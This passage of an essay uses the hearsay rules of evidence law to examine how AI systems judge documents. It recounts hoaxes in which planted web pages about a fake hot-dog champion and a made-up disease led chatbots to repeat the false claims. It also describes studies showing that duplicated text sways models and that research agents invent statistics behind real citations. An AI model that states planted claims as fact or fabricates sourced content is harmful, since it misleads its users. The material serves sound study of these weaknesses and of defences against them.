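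Wright offered in evidence three old letters written to Marsden by people who had since died. One was a friendly letter from a relative, another advised him to have his attorney deal with a parish, and the last thanked him for a church appointment. All three addressed him as an ordinary, intelligent man, though none stated that he was competent. The judges agreed that the letters were not admissible merely as evidence of their writers' opinions, but disagreed about whether Marsden had done anything that would make the letters relevant to his own conduct. Baron Parke reasoned that an express statement that Marsden was competent would have been hearsay, so a letter that implied the same thing should be treated the same way.

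The letter of thanks, apparently from a clergyman named Ellershaw, shows why a court might want to question the writer. According to testimony in the case, Ellershaw once mentioned at a party that Marsden could not play whist, and Marsden was then put at a side table to play cards with the children. Ellershaw's respectful letter may have been mere politeness to a patron.

Parke also imagined a sea captain who inspects a ship and then sails in it with his family. The captain's conduct implies that the ship is seaworthy, and on Parke's reasoning it too would be hearsay. The federal rules reject this and treat conduct as a statement only if the person intended it as an assertion. A party who claims that intention has to show it. The drafters thought people are less likely to deceive when they are not trying to tell anyone anything.

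The House of Lords was still following Parke in *Regina v Kearley* (1992). After the police arrested Kearley on a drugs charge, several people telephoned his house to ask for drugs. The Lords ruled the calls inadmissible as evidence that he was a dealer. Lord Bridge recognised the opposing argument that the callers had no thought of misleading anyone. Marshall is unconvinced by that argument, because a liar can mislead by hints as well as by statements, and an implication is often more ambiguous than a plain assertion.

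Tribe gives an example that supports Marshall. In 1971 James Schlesinger, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters he was taking his wife and daughters to the site of a nuclear test in Alaska. Schlesinger was apparently trying to calm public fears, so although the trip looks like the captain boarding the ship, it may not have shown what he thought about the danger.

Links and citations are similar implied assertions. Someone who cites a paper implies that they have read it and think it worth relying on, and both search engines and readers treat citations as a sign of quality. The drafters of the federal rules wrote that the weight of such conduct depends heavily on whether the person was relying on the belief it implies. A captain who sails with his family may drown with them if he is wrong about the ship, whereas an author who cites a paper without reading it usually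 risks very little.

### From "the page says so" to "it is so"

An AI system that answers from documents can report the pump's arrival in two ways. "According to the supplier's email, the pump arrived on 3 March" is a claim about the email, which anyone can check by opening it, while "The pump arrived on 3 March" is a claim about the pump. If the system makes the second claim and cites the email, it is taking the clerk's word for the date, but an ordinary citation check will find nothing wrong because the email does contain that date.

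Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, showed in February 2026 how easy this can be to exploit. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes publishing an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. The other names were a mix of invented people and real reporters who had agreed to take part. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries were presenting the ranking as fact. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) adds that the article took 20 minutes to write, and that Google's Gemini repeated the claim while Anthropic's Claude did not.

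The subject made the trick easier. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so Germain had little competition. When a Business Insider reporter, Katie Notopoulos, published a rival ranking with herself on top, the AI answer still named Germain. He suspects that the software counted other pages that repeated his claim as support for it, including his own BBC article, which said the claim was false.

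Germain also found commercial examples, including a company's fake study of a medical product. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that by May 2025 people in the search industry had noticed Google's AI answers citing lists in which companies ranked themselves first.

In May 2026 Google expanded the definition of spam on its policy page to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*, the sentence defining spam had not previously mentioned AI, and sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from results. The change may deter some dishonest publishers, but it doesn't address honest publishers' mistakes or stop a model from stating a page's claim as fact.

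Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had run a more elaborate hoax two years earlier. Her team invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts that, beginning in early 2024, the team put two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked) online. By that April, Microsoft's Copilot had described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini had attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it.

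Some of these answers responded to questions that already used the word bixonimania, which is a weaker test because the question implies the disease exists. Others responded to descriptions of symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the chatbots first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and named bixonimania only after she ruled those out.

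The preprints made little effort to hide that they were a joke. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the methods section stated that the entire paper was made up. A court that excluded the papers as hearsay would have been worried that the declarants were insincere, but these declarants had admitted it in writing. A system that accepted everything in the papers, including that admission, would have reported that the disease was invented.

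Human readers missed the confession too. Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026) reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the preprints as legitimate sources in an article in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the condition look more credible to the chatbots. The citation implied that somebody had read the paper and trusted it, which was evidently untrue. The journal later retracted the article, and the preprint server removed both preprints.

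Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to show how false claims enter the text that models learn from. Only a few months passed between the first posts and the answers in April 2024, so some of the systems may have found the pages through live search rather than learned the claims in training. Those chatbots are long out of date, although Germain's trick worked on systems from 2026.

Both hoaxes show that the failure happens, but not how often. A developer could measure its frequency by giving a system documents that contain known falsehoods and asking it first what each document claims, then what is true. A system that distinguishes the two should report the false claim accurately in the first answer and decline to endorse it in the second. Without the first question, a system could do well by ignoring its documents altogether.

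### Attribution, and documents that nobody can question

The simplest remedy is to name the declarant in the answer, and the name must be in the sentence that makes the claim. "According to Thomas Germain's website, the champion is Thomas Germain" would have warned most readers. A small link at the end of the sentence is much less effective because, as Germain points out, people rarely click on the links in AI answers. The attribution should also mention any obvious interest the declarant has in the matter.

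Attribution would have helped less with bixonimania. Many readers take "according to a preprint" as a recommendation, and the phrase leaves out the one fact they needed, the confession in the methods section. Constant attribution would also be tiresome, since a user who asks for a supplier's telephone number does not want to be told who entered it in the directory. Attribution makes most sense when a claim matters to the decision and depends on one person's word.

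An agent can also attribute a claim correctly and later treat it as fact. Michael McHugh, a judge on Australia's highest court, warned of something similar in a 1992 case that Marshall quotes. He wrote that the hearsay rule would be meaningless if a court refused to accept a statement as direct proof of a fact, but used it to prove the speaker's state of mind and then inferred the same fact from that. An agent might record "the supplier gives 3 March" and later approve the supplier's invoice as on time, which accepts the date as true even though the agent's notes only attribute it to the supplier.

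Attribution omits the most important part of the court's remedy, since nobody can cross-examine a document. Asking a chatbot more questions about the email does not solve this problem. The model can suggest reasons the clerk might have been wrong, but it has no access to what the clerk knew. Still, an agent can look up something relevant to each of the four dangers.

| Danger | Question for the clerk in court | What an agent can check |
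|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Did "delivered" mean handed to the carrier or received by the customer? | How the supplier uses the word elsewhere, and how the contract defines it |
| Insincerity | Would a late delivery have cost your employer money? | Whether someone with no stake in the date also recorded it |
| Faulty memory | How long after the event did you write this? | The date of the email, and any record made at the time |
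| Faulty perception | Did you see the pump arrive? | Where the clerk works, and who was at the warehouse door |

The agent can also write to the clerk and ask. The clerk would answer without an oath and with time to prepare, so this is a poor substitute for cross-examination, but it may be enough to clear up an ambiguity. If the supplier uses "delivered" for the day it hands goods to the carrier, the email and the scan log are both accurate, because the pump left on 3 March and arrived on 6 March. The deadline was 5 March, so whether the pump was late depends on which event the contract counts as delivery.

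## Secondhand statements that courts accept

A court that refused all hearsay could hardly try a commercial case, because the people who pack, ship and invoice goods leave records but seldom remember a particular order. Richter (2018), in *Goldilocks and the Rule 803 Hearsay Exceptions*, counts thirty-seven circumstances in which the federal rules admit a secondhand statement. Most of these exceptions depend on assumptions about when people tend to be accurate even though nobody can question them.

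Rule 803 lists exceptions that apply whether or not the declarant could testify. They range from a witness's own earlier notes to inscriptions in family Bibles. The exceptions in Rule 804 apply only if the declarant is unavailable, for example because they have died, cannot remember or refuse to answer. The declarant is nearly always unavailable to an agent that reads documents, so the reasons behind both lists are useful to it.

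### Records that a business relies on

The exception for business records does most of the work in commercial cases. In the House Judiciary Committee's text of the rules, Rule 803(6) has five conditions:

- Someone with knowledge of the event made the record at or near the time, or passed on the information for it.
- The organisation kept the record in the course of a regular activity, which need not be for profit.
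- The organisation made such records as a regular practice.
- A custodian or other qualified witness confirms all this, in testimony or in a certificate.
- The opponent does not show that the source of the information, or the way the record came about, makes it untrustworthy.

The drafters' notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 28, Appendix—Rules of Evidence* (2021) give several reasons for trusting business records. Businesses check them systematically, and clerks become precise through repetition. The business also acts on the records and loses money if they are wrong. The employee who makes the entry usually has a duty to get it right.

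Older law required a party to call everyone who had gathered, passed on or written down the information, or else explain their absence. The modern rule does not even require the party to identify them. A Senate committee gave the example of a record of a shipment's contents. It is enough to show that the company regularly based such records on reports from its receiving agent. (If an outsider supplied the information, that person's statement needs an exception of its own.)

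The rule also does not require records to be perfect. Richter describes *United States v. McGill* (1992), a tax case in which some of a bank's deposit tickets lacked the taxpayer's number. The appeals court accepted the tickets because occasional lapses did not undermine the general practice.

### A record made for a lawsuit

On the night of 25 December 1940, a train had an accident at a grade crossing in Massachusetts. Two days later the engineer gave a signed statement to a railroad superintendent and a state official. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered his statement as a business record, arguing that it took such statements in the regular course of its business.

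Douglas (1943) rejected this argument in *Palmer v. Hoffman*, writing for the US Supreme Court. He wrote that payrolls and bills of lading help a railroad to run, but that the primary use of an accident report is "in litigating, not in railroading". If regularity were enough, any company could routinely record its own version of every accident and offer the records as evidence, and a law firm's preparations for trial would qualify too.

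The lower court had been blunter, describing the engineer's statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". Judge Charles Clark dissented, objecting that if a motive to misrepresent were enough to exclude a record, almost any grocer's account book would be excluded, since a grocer gains by overstating what customers owe. This is a good objection, because courts had long accepted self-serving ledgers. But a ledger seems to differ from the engineer's statement because the grocer also needs it to run the shop.

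Rule 803(6) presumes that routine records are admissible but lets the opponent point to something suspicious, which is the fifth condition on the list. Its drafters decided that no formula could separate good records from bad in advance. A 2014 amendment clarified that the burden is on the opponent. Courts now routinely exclude records, such as an insurance adjuster's report, if the opponent shows that somebody prepared them with litigation in mind.

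Much of the web consists of records made to persuade. A software company may publish a comparison of rival products every month and always rank itself first. An agent that treats regular publication as a sign of reliability makes the mistake that Douglas warned about.

### Officials, scholars and damaging admissions

Rule 803(8) admits three kinds of public record: an account of the office's own activities, observations that an official had a legal duty to report, and factual findings from an authorised investigation. Under this exception, a prosecutor cannot use investigative findings or police observations against a defendant. Courts accept public records because officials probably do their duty and probably would not remember the details without the record. Here also, the opponent can keep a record out by showing that it is untrustworthy.

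Cases in which opponents challenged government reports illustrate the rule better than its text does. In *Ellis v. International Playtex* (1984), the appeals court held that the jury should have seen a federal disease agency's study linking tampons to toxic shock syndrome. The agency was expert and had no apparent motive except to inform the public. In *City of New York v. Pullman* (1981), by contrast, the court excluded a government transport agency's report on faulty subway cars because it was an interim staff report based on data from the companies the city was suing. In *Nachtsheim v. Beech Aircraft* (1988), the court upheld the exclusion of an aviation agency's release that the agency had cancelled almost ten years before the manufacturer built the aircraft in question.

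A retrieval system might well rank all three documents highly, since each comes from a government body and is on the right subject. They differ in their status, where their data came from and whether they were still in force. Software can store a document's status and whether it is still in force alongside the text.

Rule 803(18) admits a statement from a learned treatise or periodical only if an expert witness relies on it or is questioned about it, and an expert or the judge establishes that the publication is a reliable authority. The party may then read the passage to the jury, but the jury does not receive the publication itself. The drafters accepted that scholars have good reason to be accurate, because they write for other professionals who can expose their mistakes. They worried more that jurors would misunderstand the text without an expert's help. The hoax papers on bixonimania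 would have failed the reliability requirement, since no honest expert would have called them an authority.

Courts also accept some statements because they hurt the person who made them. Under Rule 804(b)(3), a court may admit a statement by someone unavailable to testify if it was so contrary to their financial interests, or so likely to expose them to liability, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. In criminal cases, a statement that exposes the person who made it to prosecution also needs corroborating circumstances. Suppose the carrier's driver texted his manager that he had left the pump in his van for three days and expected to pay the penalty, and has since died. The text is believable because it could have cost him money.

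This exception is easy to confuse with the rule on an opposing party's own statements. Under that rule, the manufacturer can use almost anything the supplier's employees wrote about their work, flattering or not, against the supplier. Richter explains that the rule rests on fairness between adversaries. It gives an agent no reason to think such statements are true.

### Old documents and exceptional cases

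Rule 803(16), the exception for ancient documents, originally covered any statement in an authenticated document at least 20 years old. Its main justification was that an old document probably predates the dispute, so its author had no reason to slant it. This argument was always weak, because an earlier dispute could have given the author a reason to slant the document.

The hearsay exception for documents at least 20 years old did little harm while such documents were scarce. But by 2017, enormous numbers of emails and web pages from the late 1990s were about to turn 20, and the exception required no other sign of reliability. The advisory committee feared that parties would use it to admit masses of unreliable electronic text. The rule now covers only documents prepared before 1 January 1998. An index of the web has the same problem, because a false claim stays false however long it has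 been online, and an old page is more likely to be out of date.

The residual exception, Rule 807, covers statements that fit no other exception. The judge must find that the statement has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, considering the circumstances in which it was made and any corroboration. The statement must also be more probative than any other evidence the proponent can get with reasonable effort, and the proponent must give the opponent notice.

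The model for this exception was *Dallas County v. Commercial Union* (1961). A courthouse tower had collapsed, and the county's insurance covered lightning but not structural weakness. Investigators found charred timbers. To show that something other than lightning might have charred them, the insurer offered a local newspaper article, more than 50 years old, about a fire in the courthouse during its construction. No established exception applied, but the court admitted the article. It thought no small-town reporter would have described a courthouse fire that never happened, presumably because every reader could have checked.

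### Routine, duty and motive

Most of the trust in these exceptions comes from routine, a duty to be accurate, and the lack of a motive to mislead.

| Exception | Routine | Duty to be accurate | No motive to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business records | Required | Usually part of the job | Opponent may show a motive |
| Public records | Usual | Official duty | Opponent may show a motive |
| Learned treatises | No | Professional standards | Author writes for peers, with a reputation at stake |
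| Statements against interest | No | No | Statement harms the speaker |
| Ancient documents | No | No | Document probably predates the dispute |

A statement does not need all three to be accepted. A grocer has an obvious motive to falsify a ledger, but the routine of keeping it makes up for that. The driver's text is supported only by the driver's lack of self-interest. The exception for ancient documents has the least support, and the committee had to cut it back.

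Some exceptions do not fit the table. Courts also admit remarks that people make while watching an event or in the shock of it, on the theory that they have no time to invent a lie. Judge Richard Posner attacked this theory in 2014, citing research that a lie can take less than a second to invent. An agent that reads social media posts about breaking news should probably not trust them more for being spontaneous.

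### What language models reward

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured which sources language models favour when documents disagree. They tested 13 models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They made 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about 373 people, places, products and other things, all fictional so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible.

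The sources, also fictional, included newspapers with ordinary-sounding names, government agencies such as a civil registry, named individuals, and social media users with handles like @GrantedMortal7505. Each model saw two conflicting tables and had to choose answer A or B. The researchers repeated every question with the tables in the opposite order, because models often favour one position.

They defined a model's preference as the change in its answer when the sources appeared:

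preference for A's source = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

If a model gives answer A a 50% probability when neither table has a source, and 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a newspaper, it has a 20-point preference for the agency. Averaging over all the pairs removes the effect of the particular facts.

All 13 models preferred a table with any source to one without. Overall, they ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 of the models preferred both government and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. All of them also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, even though it was the right answer.

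The ranking partly matches the law. Public records have their own exception, but newspapers have none, so the insurer in the courthouse case had to rely on special circumstances. The models, however, were given only a source's name, with no information about how an agency had compiled its table or whether it had a stake in the answer.

The ranking also collapsed easily. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media users in three ways:

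- Two users each supplied an identical table. All 13 models switched to the users' answer, and the average preference moved by 34 points.
- One table named both users as its source. The preference moved by only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government.
- The same user's table appeared twice. The preference moved by 30 points, and all the models switched again.

A second copy of the text therefore influenced the models much more than a second supporter, which had little effect. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition reduced its effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

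Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to answer questions with a repeated table as the original model answered them without the repetition. They combined this with a prompt to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government source and an unattributed table, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The result held for kinds of sources that the model had not seen in training.

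These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the largest has 72 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026. They also had to answer immediately, without reasoning step by step. A stronger model that reasons first might detect that two tables are identical, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current frontier systems.

Later findings are mixed. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that models are sensitive to at least some kinds of shared origin, but also that a claimed source changes how much weight they give a message, even when nothing authenticates the claim. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes an experiment in which duplicating a retrieved passage did not change the answers' overall accuracy. Repetition may matter most when documents conflict, which is also when an agent most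 needs to weigh them properly.

### Why ten copies are not ten witnesses

Suppose the pump arrived on either 3 March or 6 March, and both dates are equally likely at first. A source that is right three times out of four gives 3 March. The likelihood ratio is 3:1, so the probability of 3 March rises to 75%.

If ten such sources reach the same date independently, their ratios multiply to 3^10, or 59,049:1, and the probability is above 99.99%. But if nine of them copied the first, they would have given 3 March whether or not it was true, so each copy has a ratio of 1:1 and the probability stays at 75%.

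Real copies are often imperfect, so a second copy can add a little evidence. Suppose several colleagues read a delivery date from the same schedule, which is right 75% of the time, and each misreads it 10% of the time. If one colleague reports 3 March, the probability that this date is correct is 70%. A second matching report raises it to 74%, because it makes a misreading less likely. More matching reports can bring the probability close to 75% but never above it, because they can't correct an error in the schedule itself. Treating the first two reports as independent would give 84%. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) makes the general point that counting each source only once can discard some evidence, even though it avoids the larger error of double counting.

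The law sometimes accepts what many people repeat. For example, courts admit a community's reputation about old land boundaries, on the theory that people with personal knowledge have contributed to the discussion. Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking was not based on anyone's personal knowledge, no matter how many pages mentioned it.

Software can remove copies before a model sees them, but only if it recognises them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested this on models that judged news reports. A detector that compared wording never caught an article that a language model had rewritten. A filter that checked whether each report added new names or quotations worked better. It cut the share of lies that a model accepted because of reworded copies from 67% to between 14% and 41%, depending on the test. It helped least with Gemini Flash, which often accepted a claim after a single report.

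The filter has serious limits. It recognised only 17% of the ordinary news reports that derived from a shared source, and an attacker can defeat it by inventing new details. If it misses one copy out of ten, the judge still sees two apparent sources. Networks of sites that coordinate a false claim are even harder to detect, because each site can write its own story without copying another. Schuster and colleagues connect their results to repeated disinformation of this kind, which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, documented in 2024.

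### Is the type of source a good guide to truth?

Critics of the hearsay exceptions have long doubted that categories can identify reliable statements. The evidence scholar Charles McCormick complained in 1938 that "too much worthless evidence will fit the categories" and that too much useful evidence would not. Schuster and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their models' ranking, because lobbyists can capture institutions and an individual may know more than an official body. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

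The objection holds for source types but is weaker against the business records rule, which depends on how an organisation made a particular record. The same railroad produced reliable payrolls and a suspect accident report, and a model that ranked sources by name would have to treat the two alike.

Even a good category needs a way to exclude unreliable statements, such as the clause on untrustworthy records. Richter proposes extending that clause to more of Rule 803, so that a statement in a favoured category would still be admitted unless the opponent showed a specific reason to distrust it. This seems a sensible pattern for an agent, but nobody will object on its behalf, so it would have to look for such reasons itself by checking whether a record is preliminary, cancelled or favourable to whoever wrote it.

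### The email and the log

The carrier's log fits the business records rule well. If the driver scanned the pump at the manufacturer's door, someone with knowledge made the entry at the time. The carrier scans every parcel and uses the results to run its business, and a records manager could certify this. The supplier could still argue that drivers often scan parcels hours after leaving them. But the carrier has no obvious reason to record a delivery later than it happened. (To the extent that the scanner made the entry without human input, the question is whether the machine worked.)

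The email is weaker evidence of arrival. The supplier's clerk probably knew when the pump left but not when it reached the customer, and the email is not a statement against interest because the date helps the supplier. The residual exception is unlikely to help, because the log is better evidence and easy to obtain. If the clerk sends a standard message after every dispatch, a judge might admit the email as a business record of the dispatch. But an email written after the manufacturer had complained looks more like the engineer's statement in *Palmer*.

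An agent can check most of this from the documents. It can compare the email's date with the date of the first complaint, and see whether the supplier sends the same message for other orders. It may also find an invoice and a page on the supplier's website that give 3 March. If both take the date from the supplier's dispatch system, the agent should count them and the email as one source.

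## Reports of reports

The colleague's one-page summary of the pump contract is a statement about another document. If the agent copies the deadline from the summary into its notes and later answers from the notes, the user receives a report of a report of a report. The four hearsay dangers arise again with each new speaker.

*Rule 805* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2012) allows a court to admit hearsay within hearsay if each part meets the conditions of an exception. The drafters gave the example of a hospital record that states a patient's age, which a clerk learned from the patient's wife. The clerk's entry falls under the exception for business records. The wife was not doing the hospital's business when she spoke, so her statement needs its own exception, and it qualifies under the one for statements made to obtain medical treatment.

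A layer can also qualify because it is not hearsay, as the official comment on *Rule 805* of the Tennessee Rules of Evidence points out. If a manager's memo records that the supplier said "I accept your offer", the acceptance is a verbal act, and only the memo needs a hearsay exception.

### The bystanders in *Johnson v. Lutz*

John Johnson died when his motorcycle collided with a truck at a New York intersection, and the evidence about how it happened conflicted sharply. The defendants offered a report that a policeman had filed at the station house. A 1928 statute seemed to make the report admissible. It allowed into evidence any record made in the regular course of business, and provided that the record-keeper's lack of personal knowledge could affect the record's weight but not its admissibility.

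The trial judge excluded the report anyway, and New York's highest court agreed. Hubbs (1930), in *Johnson v. Lutz*, explained the problem the legislature had been trying to fix. Since 1815, shopkeepers had been able to prove an account from their books only if they showed, among other things, that they kept honest books and employed no clerk. A business with dozens of clerks could not meet that test. The statute let such a business use its records without calling every clerk as a witness, because each clerk had a duty to report sales accurately. The bystanders who spoke to the policeman had no duty to tell him anything. He had arrived after the crash, and nobody knew whether they had seen it or were repeating what others had told them.

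New York courts still apply this reasoning. The New York Appellate Digest (2015) describes a case in which a woman said that a car had hit her while she crossed the street with the light in her favour. The defendants said she had darted out on a bicycle. The police report supported them, but the officer could not remember who had given him that account, and the appeals court found that no hearsay exception covered it. If the officer had recorded his own observations while on duty, the report could have qualified as a business record.

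An ordinary citation check would find nothing wrong with either police report, because the weak layer is inside the report, in what someone told the officer. An agent has to look for that person, and should treat the claim as anonymous if the report does not identify them.

### Experts who rely on other people's findings

Expert witnesses often depend on secondhand information, because nobody can personally repeat the research in their field. The U.S. Code's *Rule 703. Bases of an Expert's Opinion Testimony* therefore lets an expert base an opinion on inadmissible material if experts in that field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. According to the Advisory Committee on Rules, this does not cover the opinion of an "accidentologist" who works out the point of impact in a car crash from bystanders' statements. If it did, the defendants in *Johnson v. Lutz* could have hired an expert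 to bring the bystanders' statements back into court.

Even when an expert reasonably relies on reports, a party might call the expert mainly to get those reports before a jury that could not otherwise hear them. Courts used to disagree about how to handle this. According to the drafters' notes in the U.S. Code (2011), one appeals court in 1988 let an FBI agent pass on an informant's statements as part of an opinion about code words. Another held in 1997 that a judge should not have admitted such hearsay without telling jurors how they could use it.

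A 2000 amendment created a presumption against disclosure. The party that calls the expert may reveal the inadmissible material to the jury only if its value in helping the jury evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs the risk that the jury will misuse it. On request, the judge must tell the jury not to treat the material as proof. The other side may still disclose it.

This would be a bad rule for AI systems. It keeps weak material from a jury that might trust it too much, but hiding the basis of an opinion can make it look stronger than it is. In court, the opponent can usually obtain the expert's data before trial and ask about it. A person reading an AI answer sees only what the system displays, so the system should show the basis for its answer.

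### The absent analyst in *Smith v. Arizona*

In December 2019, police in Arizona found Jason Smith in a shed with what looked like a large quantity of drugs. A laboratory analyst, Elizabeth Rast, tested eight items and wrote up her results, but she left the laboratory before the trial. The prosecution replaced her as a witness with a colleague, Greggory Longoni, who had taken no part in the case. Prosecutors told the court that he would give an "independent opinion" and that they expected him to reach the same conclusion.

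Longoni read Rast's records, told the jury which tests she had run, and identified the drugs just as she had. When the prosecutor asked whether anyone had run a blank test to rule out contamination, he answered, "According to the notes, yes."

The US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, but the right covers only statements that the prosecution offers for their truth. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), Arizona argued that Rast's statements merely explained Longoni's opinion. Justice Elena Kagan rejected that argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion. She reasoned that when a statement must be true to support an opinion, a party that offers it as support is offering it for its truth. If Rast had made up her results, Longoni's opinion would have been worthless. Longoni had become Rast's "mouthpiece", and Smith could not question her.

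The Court did not decide whether Arizona had violated Smith's rights. It sent the case back for the state court to consider whether Rast's records were testimonial, which depends on whether she made them mainly for use in a prosecution. Kagan added that Longoni could properly have described how the laboratory usually worked and said what would follow if certain test results were true, leaving the prosecution to prove the results separately.

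Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the lower court's judgment could not stand, but he called the majority's reasoning a "crippling wound on modern evidence law". Courts had stopped requiring hypothetical questions because the questions were artificial and confusing. At the trial of President Garfield's assassin, the defence asked a psychiatrist one that was more than 200 words long. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which maintains the federal rules, is still considering the problem, and its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for May includes an update on *Smith* and Rule 703.

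Kagan's test is useful for AI systems even though they have no counterpart to a constitutional right to confront witnesses. Developers often have a second model review the first one's answer. If the reviewer reads only the first model's notes, its approval is worth something only if the notes are true. The reviewer can catch bad reasoning from the notes but not a false note, so its agreement should not count as a second source.

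### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Deep research systems divide a question among several agents, and an agent may see only what another agent wrote. In a common design, a search tool condenses web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report from those notes. The orchestrator is in much the same position as Longoni.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on a leading benchmark for this kind of research. The researchers sampled up to ten sentences per agent on each of 20 tasks from the benchmark.

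The standard test of citations compares the final report with the sources it cites. Hirsch and colleagues instead compared each agent's output with what that agent had received, and assumed that what it had received was correct. An agent that accurately repeats a false note passes this test, and the blame stays with the agent that wrote the note. They distinguished four errors:

- **Hallucination:** the inputs do not fully support the sentence.
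- **Uncited input reliance:** the inputs support the sentence, but only with the help of a passage that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** cited passages support the sentence, but the agent left it without a citation.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent cited something, but left out a source that the sentence needs.

A language model, GPT-5 mini, carried out the test in five steps:

1. It copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. Software confirms that the passages are verbatim, and the model checks that together they support the whole sentence. If the inputs do not support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
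2. It identifies the citations that belong to each passage.
3. It removes the passages without citations and checks whether the rest still support the sentence. If they do not, the error is uncited input reliance.
4. It identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear among the sentence's own, and checks the support once more. If the support fails, the citations are insufficient. Otherwise the sentence is correct.

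To check the method, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two of them labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The method gave the same label as the students in 76% of cases. Some agreement would occur by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was 0.62, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 37% agreement. The students' kappa with each other, before the third one stepped in, was 0.71, so the method was somewhat less consistent than a second person. With about one label in four in dispute, small differences between agents mean little, but some of the differences were very large.

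| Mistakes in the output of each component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several search results | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Components that worked from one page at a time did far better than those that combined several. AI-Q's extracts had an easier test, which checked only whether the page supported the extract. But MS-Agent's one-page summaries were tested with the procedure for generated text and had the lowest rate, so the easier test cannot fully explain the difference.

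The strength of the models matters too. AI-Q's researcher ran on a small model, Nemotron Nano 30B, while its orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2. TrajectoryKit used the small gpt-oss-20b throughout, and its orchestrator failed on nearly every sentence. Nobody has yet changed only the models in one of these systems, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures come from combining documents rather than from weak models.

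### Which agent caused the final error

Many of an agent's mistakes never reach the user, because later agents do not use everything they receive. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also worked backwards from unsupported sentences in the final reports. They tested the orchestrator first. If it had handled a sentence correctly, they followed the supporting passages to the agent that wrote them and repeated the test on that agent.

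In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors traced to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher, even though the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. The orchestrator accounted for 52.6% of the errors in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. These shares probably overstate the orchestrator's part, because the trace stops at the first failure it reaches. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the error is counted only against the orchestrator.

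About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Hallucinations made up 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal number of an agent's note, which is useless to a reader.

Some errors passed through several agents uncorrected. In one AI-Q run, the search tool's summary described a commitment by the US Space Force to share tracking data with civilian users. None of the retrieved pages mentioned it. The researcher repeated the commitment with links to real articles, and the orchestrator put a shorter version in its report with the same links. Both the researcher and the orchestrator handled their inputs correctly. In another run, the researcher invented a procedure for scheduling cloud servers, including commands that do not exist in the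 official documentation it cited. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague recommendation, which is harder to recognise as false than a made-up command.

Two changes to AI-Q were then tested separately on 50 tasks. One replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages they cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." Citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support, rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and to 69.6% with the instruction. The share of citations that were useful rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The quality of the reports barely changed.

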